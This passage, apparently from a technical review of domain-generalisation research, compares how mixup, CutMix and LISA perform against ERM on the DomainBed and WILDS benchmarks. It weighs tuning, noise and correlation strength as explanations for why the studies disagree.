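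The effect is smaller on photographs but still larger than most differences between methods. ERM's accuracy on TerraIncognita was 47.2% with training-domain validation and 52.7% with test-domain (oracle) validation. A new method tuned on the test domain could therefore appear to beat ERM tuned on the training domains by 5.5 points without being any better.

### Mixup against ERM in 2020

DomainBed's version of mixup follows the early cross-domain work of Xu, Yan, Wang and their colleagues. It takes two examples from a random pair of training domains and blends their images and labels, whatever the labels are. This matches the row for different colours and any labels in the worked linear example, where the model learned exactly the same weights as ERM.

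Two images paired under this scheme rarely share a label. If all classes were equally common, they would do so one time in 7 on PACS, one in 65 on Office-Home and one in 345 on DomainNet. DomainBed is therefore a poor test of same-label mixing, and gains from its version of mixup are unlikely to come from cancelling a cue while the label stays fixed.

The table gives accuracy under training-domain validation, with standard errors, and mixup's lead over ERM in percentage points under each model selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire study three times, including the hyperparameter search, so the standard errors include chance variation from tuning. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

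| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | Lead | Lead, cross-validation | Lead, oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.9 ± 0.1 | −0.1 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.3 ± 0.5 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.1 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
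| TerraIncognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 48.9 ± 0.8 | +1.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 39.6 ± 0.1 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Average | 67.0 | 67.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Mixup and ERM tied on average, and none of the eight alternatives to ERM beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. Mixup did better than ERM on Office-Home and worse on DomainNet under all three rules. It was also ahead on VLCS under all three, though its lead under the first rule was smaller than the error. How it compared with ERM on PACS and TerraIncognita depended on the rule.

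Colored MNIST is the only dataset in the suite built around a spurious correlation, and mixup did not reduce models' reliance on it. On the domain with reversed colours, ERM and mixup both scored 10.0% under training-domain validation, the accuracy expected of a model that uses only colour. Even with oracle selection, mixup reached only 28.8% on average, against 30.0% for ERM. These results agree with the linear analysis.

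The gain on TerraIncognita came almost entirely from one camera location, L100, where mixup raised accuracy from 50.8% to 60.6%. At the other three locations, accuracy changed by −1.4, +0.6 and −2.4 points. If mixup had stopped the model from relying on backgrounds in general, the gain should have been more even across locations.

### Two later reruns

In *HMOE*, Qu, Faney and colleagues (2022) reran part of DomainBed with newer pretrained weights for ResNet-50 because they considered the 2020 results outdated. Mixup averaged 73.0% over six datasets (all but DomainNet), compared with 71.5% for ERM. Mixup ranked second of 18 methods, and ERM ranked 13th. Their own method, which also uses a form of mixup, ranked first.

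In *LatentDR*, Liu, Khose and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of mixing on the five larger datasets. They took the figures for MixStyle, which blends image style instead of pixels, from earlier papers.

| Training method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 76.7% | 84.1% | 64.8% | 47.0% | 41.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixup | 76.9% | 83.1% | 67.0% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 63.6% |
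| CutMix | 74.9% | 80.4% | 66.9% | 52.1% | 43.2% | 63.5% |
| Manifold mixup | 77.8% | 84.2% | 67.4% | 46.3% | 43.0% | 63.7% |
| MixStyle | 77.9% | 85.2% | 60.4% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 60.3% |

Mixing pixels, patches or hidden features gives nearly the same average score, but results on individual benchmarks differ widely. CutMix scored 3.7 points below ERM on PACS and 5.1 points above it on TerraIncognita. This may be because PACS domains differ in drawing style, whereas each TerraIncognita camera photographs one fixed scene, which a pasted patch partly covers. MixStyle was best on PACS and VLCS but scored 7.9 points below ERM on DomainNet, even though DomainNet's domains also differ in style.

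The three studies compare like this, again as mixup's lead over ERM in percentage points:

| Dataset | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Qu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLCS | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| PACS | −1.4 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Office-Home | +1.5 | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| TerraIncognita | +1.7 | +3.7 | +1.0 |
| DomainNet | −1.6 | not tested | +1.1 |

The evidence that mixup helps is most convincing on Office-Home. Mixup improved results in every study, and both studies that reported domains separately found gains on all four. Office-Home also has by far the fewest images per class and domain, about 60, so a model can easily memorise them. A general remedy for overfitting should therefore help most on this dataset.

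### Why the studies disagree

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz always mixed examples from different domains, while Liu and colleagues paired examples without regard to domain. This difference can't explain much of the Office-Home result, which was positive under both pairing rules.

Tuning probably mattered more. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method, including ERM, and their search covered weight decay and dropout, which also limit overfitting. The later studies used fixed settings for both ERM and mixup. On Office-Home, the untuned ERM of Liu and colleagues scored 64.8% and their mixup 67.0%, still below the 67.5% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got from tuned ERM. Better tuning may therefore have achieved part of the same gain without mixup.

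The mixing weights may have differed too. DomainBed's default distribution is Beta(0.2, 0.2), which usually mixes lightly: in about two-thirds of draws, one image makes up at least 90% of the blend. For the search, however, the 2020 paper lists values of α from 1 to 10,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. At α = 100, the middle of that scale, 19 draws in 20 fall between 0.43 and 0.57, so nearly every training image is a roughly even blend of two. The range may be a misprint, since it excludes the default and matches the one listed for an unrelated setting of IRM. If it is correct, the 2020 study tested much stronger mixing than Qu and colleagues, who used the default. This could explain why mixup lost on PACS in one study and won in the other.

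The pretrained weights also changed between the 2020 results and the rerun by Qu and colleagues. On the four datasets other than DomainNet and the two MNIST variants, ERM's average rose by 0.4 points and mixup's by 2.1. Qu and colleagues also switched from tuned to default settings, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the settings.

Training length may also help explain mixup's result on DomainNet. Qu and colleagues describe DomainBed's standard run as 5,000 steps, with 32 images from each training domain at each step. That is about 80 passes through the training images on PACS, but only about two on DomainNet. A model that sees each image only twice has little chance to memorise it, and mixup makes the images harder to learn from.

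Some of the disagreement is noise. Liu and colleagues give no spread for mixup, but for their own method the standard deviation between runs was 0.8 to 0.9 points on PACS and 1.5 to 1.9 on TerraIncognita. With five runs each, a one-point difference on TerraIncognita means little, while CutMix's gain of 5.1 is well outside that range. The pattern by location did recur, with mixup gaining 5.6 points at L100 and losing 3.6 at L46, compared with +9.8 and −2.4 in 2020. Something about those two cameras seems to interact with mixup, but neither study investigated what it was.

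### Mixing within clusters, and better pretrained networks

The winning method of Qu and colleagues is relevant to whether mixing has to cross domains. It sorts the training images into clusters without using domain labels and learns a separate classifier for each. Once the clusters are clear, it applies mixup only within each one. Mixup added 2.8 points on Office-Home, 1.4 on PACS, 0.5 on VLCS and 0.3 on TerraIncognita, compared with the same model without it.

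If a cluster matches a domain, mixing inside it can't average out the differences between domains. On PACS, the clusters largely followed the image styles in at least one of the tests, and mixing within them added more than the 0.8 points that ordinary cross-domain mixup added to ERM. Office-Home gives a less direct comparison because its clusters seemed to reflect how busy the background was and cut across the labelled domains. Mixing two images with similarly busy backgrounds still worked nearly as well as mixing across domains.

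Qu and colleagues also replaced ResNet-50 with a Swin Transformer, a newer design of similar size. ERM's average over the four datasets rose from 69.9% to 72.8%, more than mixup had achieved on ResNet-50 (72.1%). Their own method's lead over ERM fell from 3.1 points to about 1.5. This is only weak evidence that better pretrained features reduce the benefit of mixing, because their method contains more than mixup and they didn't test plain mixup on the newer network. All the mixup figures above come from ResNet-50, except those for the two MNIST datasets, which come from an even smaller network. ResNet-50 is much smaller than the pretrained models of 2026, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

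Some DomainBed users now question the goal of making a model treat all domains alike. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue that some useful features hold in several domains but not in all of them. They consider features that carry no further information about the domain once the label is known. Under their assumptions, requiring this across more domains cannot increase what the features reveal about the label. In their experiment, accuracy on a new domain first rose and then fell as they added training domains. The fall may have a simpler cause, since they kept the training budget fixed and each domain therefore got a smaller share of it. Their argument still applies to cross-domain mixing, because averaging across domains could blur a feature that is useful in only some of them.

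### LISA on WILDS

The DomainBed results concern mixing with unrestricted labels. For same-label mixing, the main evidence from new domains is LISA's results on WILDS. Each WILDS dataset has a fixed division into training, validation and test domains, and its own measure of success:

- **Camelyon17** consists of patches of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to detect tumours. Training uses three hospitals, validation a fourth and testing a fifth. The measure is average accuracy.
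- **FMoW** consists of satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from after 2015. The measure is accuracy in the worst test domain.
- **RxRx1** consists of microscope images of cells, and the task is to tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Training uses 33 experimental batches and testing 14 others. The measure is average accuracy.
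- **Amazon** consists of product reviews, and the task is to predict the star rating. The test reviewers are new. The measure is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which means that the model does worse for only a tenth of reviewers.

Yao and colleagues used only same-label pairs here. They combined images with CutMix and blended hidden features for the reviews. The controls applied the same operation to random pairs or to pairs from one group. The spreads are standard deviations over ten runs for Camelyon17 and three for the others.

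| Training method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | RxRx1 | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 53.8 ± 0.8 |
| Random-pair mixup | 71.2 ± 5.3 | 34.2 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |
| Within-group mixup | 75.5 ± 6.7 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 24.4 ± 0.2 | 53.8 ± 0.6 |
| LISA | 77.1 ± 6.5 | 35.5 ± 0.7 | 31.9 ± 0.8 | 54.7 ± 0.0 |

LISA comes first on all four datasets, and the methods it beats include seven others designed for changes of domain. It is the only method in the comparison that beats ERM on every dataset. That consistency is impressive, but the individual gains vary greatly in quality.

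On **Camelyon17**, LISA's lead of 6.8 points over ERM is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Its lead over within-group mixup is 1.6 points, far less than the noise. Within-group mixup never mixes examples from different hospitals, yet it achieved three-quarters of LISA's gain over ERM.

The validation hospital is also absent from training, and LISA did worse than ERM there, with 81.8% against 84.9%. Yao and colleagues point out that the test hospital's images look much more unusual, and they see LISA's smaller drop between the two hospitals as a sign of robustness. They may be right, but a gain at one new hospital and a loss at another is weak evidence for a general improvement.

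On **FMoW**, mixing random pairs produced more than half of LISA's gain. Yao and colleagues give ERM's score as 32.8% in their comparison with the controls, which would reduce LISA's lead from 3.2 points to 2.7. LISA improved accuracy on the worst domain but not overall. Its average accuracy over all the test images was 52.8%, against 53.0% for ERM.

LISA's lead over ERM on **Amazon** is tiny. The scores fit a test with 75 reviews per reviewer, in which 40 correct predictions give 53.3% and 41 give 54.7%. ERM's 53.8% would then be the average of two runs with 40 correct and one with 41, and LISA's lead would be less than one review for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. LISA's average accuracy was 1.1 points lower than ERM's.

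**RxRx1** is the only one of the four datasets where the choice of pairs clearly determined whether mixing helped. Random pairs reduced accuracy by 3.4 points, while LISA raised it by 2.0. With 1,139 classes, random pairs almost never share a label, so nearly every mixed image contained cells from two different treatments. Same-label pairs may help simply because they avoid combining treatments.

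On RxRx1, within-group mixup scored 5.5 points lower than ERM, which is odd because the two should have scored about the same. Each training batch contains one example of each treatment, so an image's only available partner from the same group should be itself. Pasting part of an image onto itself changes nothing unless the program first rotates or flips the two copies differently. Something other than the choice of partner must have differed in the within-group control.

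### How much correlation was there to cancel?

Yao and colleagues measured the association between domain and label with Cramér's V. It compares the number of examples in each combination of label and domain with the number expected if the two were unrelated. For each combination, square the difference and divide by the expected number. The sum of these is χ², and

V = √(χ² / (N · min(Y − 1, D − 1)))

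where N is the number of examples, Y the number of labels and D the number of domains. V is 0 if domain and label are unrelated, and 1 if one of them fully determines the other.

In Waterbirds, 1,113 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds and 3,554 have a land background. If bird type and background were unrelated, about 825 images would show a waterbird on land, but only 56 do. Across all four combinations of bird type and background, χ² is about 3,606, so Cramér's V = √(3,606 / 4,795) = 0.87.

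| Dataset | Cramér's V | LISA's lead over ERM, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17 | 0.0004 | 6.8 |
| RxRx1 | 0.007 | 2.0 |
| FMoW | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| Amazon | 0.34 | 0.9 |

The cancellation account predicts larger gains where there is more correlation to remove. But the largest gain comes with the weakest association and the smallest gain with the strongest, although the gains aren't strictly comparable because the measures of success differ. The association in RxRx1 is near zero because the experiment was designed so that each batch contains every treatment, which means that knowing the batch gives almost no clue to the label.

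Yao and colleagues argued that LISA lost its large advantage over ERM on their balanced datasets because there was no correlation left to remove. LISA's gains on Camelyon17 and RxRx1 also undercut this argument, since by the same reasoning it shouldn't have helped on either dataset. Those gains need a different explanation.

The linear model doesn't predict them either. When domain and label are unrelated, ERM already has the balance that balanced sampling provides, and same-label mixing did no better than balanced sampling in the earlier examples.

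CutMix pastes patches instead of averaging pixels, so tissue from each hospital keeps its own stain at full strength.

The spurious cue may not follow the recorded domains, in which case Cramér's V can't detect it. For example, tumour patches in Camelyon17 may come disproportionately from slides with a certain look. That still wouldn't support the account, because same-label pairs chosen at random wouldn't remove the correlation, and in the linear model they gave the same classifier as ERM.

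The tests of invariance on Camelyon17 give the account limited support. The divergence between the outputs for different hospitals fell from 1.54 under ERM to 0.72 under LISA. However, random-pair mixup reduced it almost as far, to 0.79, but was only 0.9 points more accurate than ERM. The divergence therefore barely reflects whatever made LISA more accurate.

### Other explanations for the gains

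The simplest explanation is that LISA reduces overfitting. RxRx1 has only about 33 training images per treatment, which is very few for a large network. Same-label CutMix can combine those 33 images into 528 different pairs, with a patch of random size and position each time, without mixing labels. If this is what helped, accuracy should also rise on held-out images from the training batches. It did, with LISA scoring 41.2% against 35.9% for ERM, and this gain of 5.3 points is more than twice the gain on new batches.

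Another possibility is that mixing increases the variation of the cue within each class. A cue can cause errors even when it isn't correlated with the label. Suppose a darker stain makes cell nuclei look denser, and dense nuclei are a sign of a tumour. The model would then raise false alarms on slides from a hospital with an unusually dark stain, even if tumours were equally common in all the training hospitals. To avoid this, the model has to learn to correct for the stain, which requires training examples with different stains and the same label.

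Same-label CutMix may help with that. It creates tumour images in which part of the tissue has one hospital's stain and part has another's, a combination that no real slide contains. Unlike cancellation, this mechanism depends on the cue staying at full strength. Blending the pixels would pull the stains towards an average and give the model less variation to learn from. It might also damage the signs of disease. Liu and colleagues quote earlier results on Camelyon17 of 63.5% for mixup and 70.8% for ERM, and suggest that blending colours or shapes can harm medical classification. In their own runs on a set of skin images, mixup scored 70.0% and ERM scored 75.8%.

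Varying the cue more directly works very well. Liu and colleagues also trained ERM on Camelyon17 with augmentation designed around the known differences between hospitals, which raised its accuracy from 72.3% to 84.3%. This 12-point gain is larger than LISA's, and it depended on knowing which features to vary. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly describe data augmentation as a way to remove features by making the model insensitive to them. Their ERM baseline already used random colour changes and greyscale conversion, so it included part of what mixup might have taught the model about colour.

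However, variation between hospitals can't fully explain the gain on Camelyon17, since within-group mixup achieved most of it without combining hospitals. Requiring partners from different domains didn't help either, and Yao and colleagues dropped that condition for Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1. On RxRx1 the condition makes almost no difference, because nearly every image with the same label comes from another batch anyway. It matters more on Camelyon17, where requiring every pair to combine two hospitals should have increased the gain if combining hospitals were its source.
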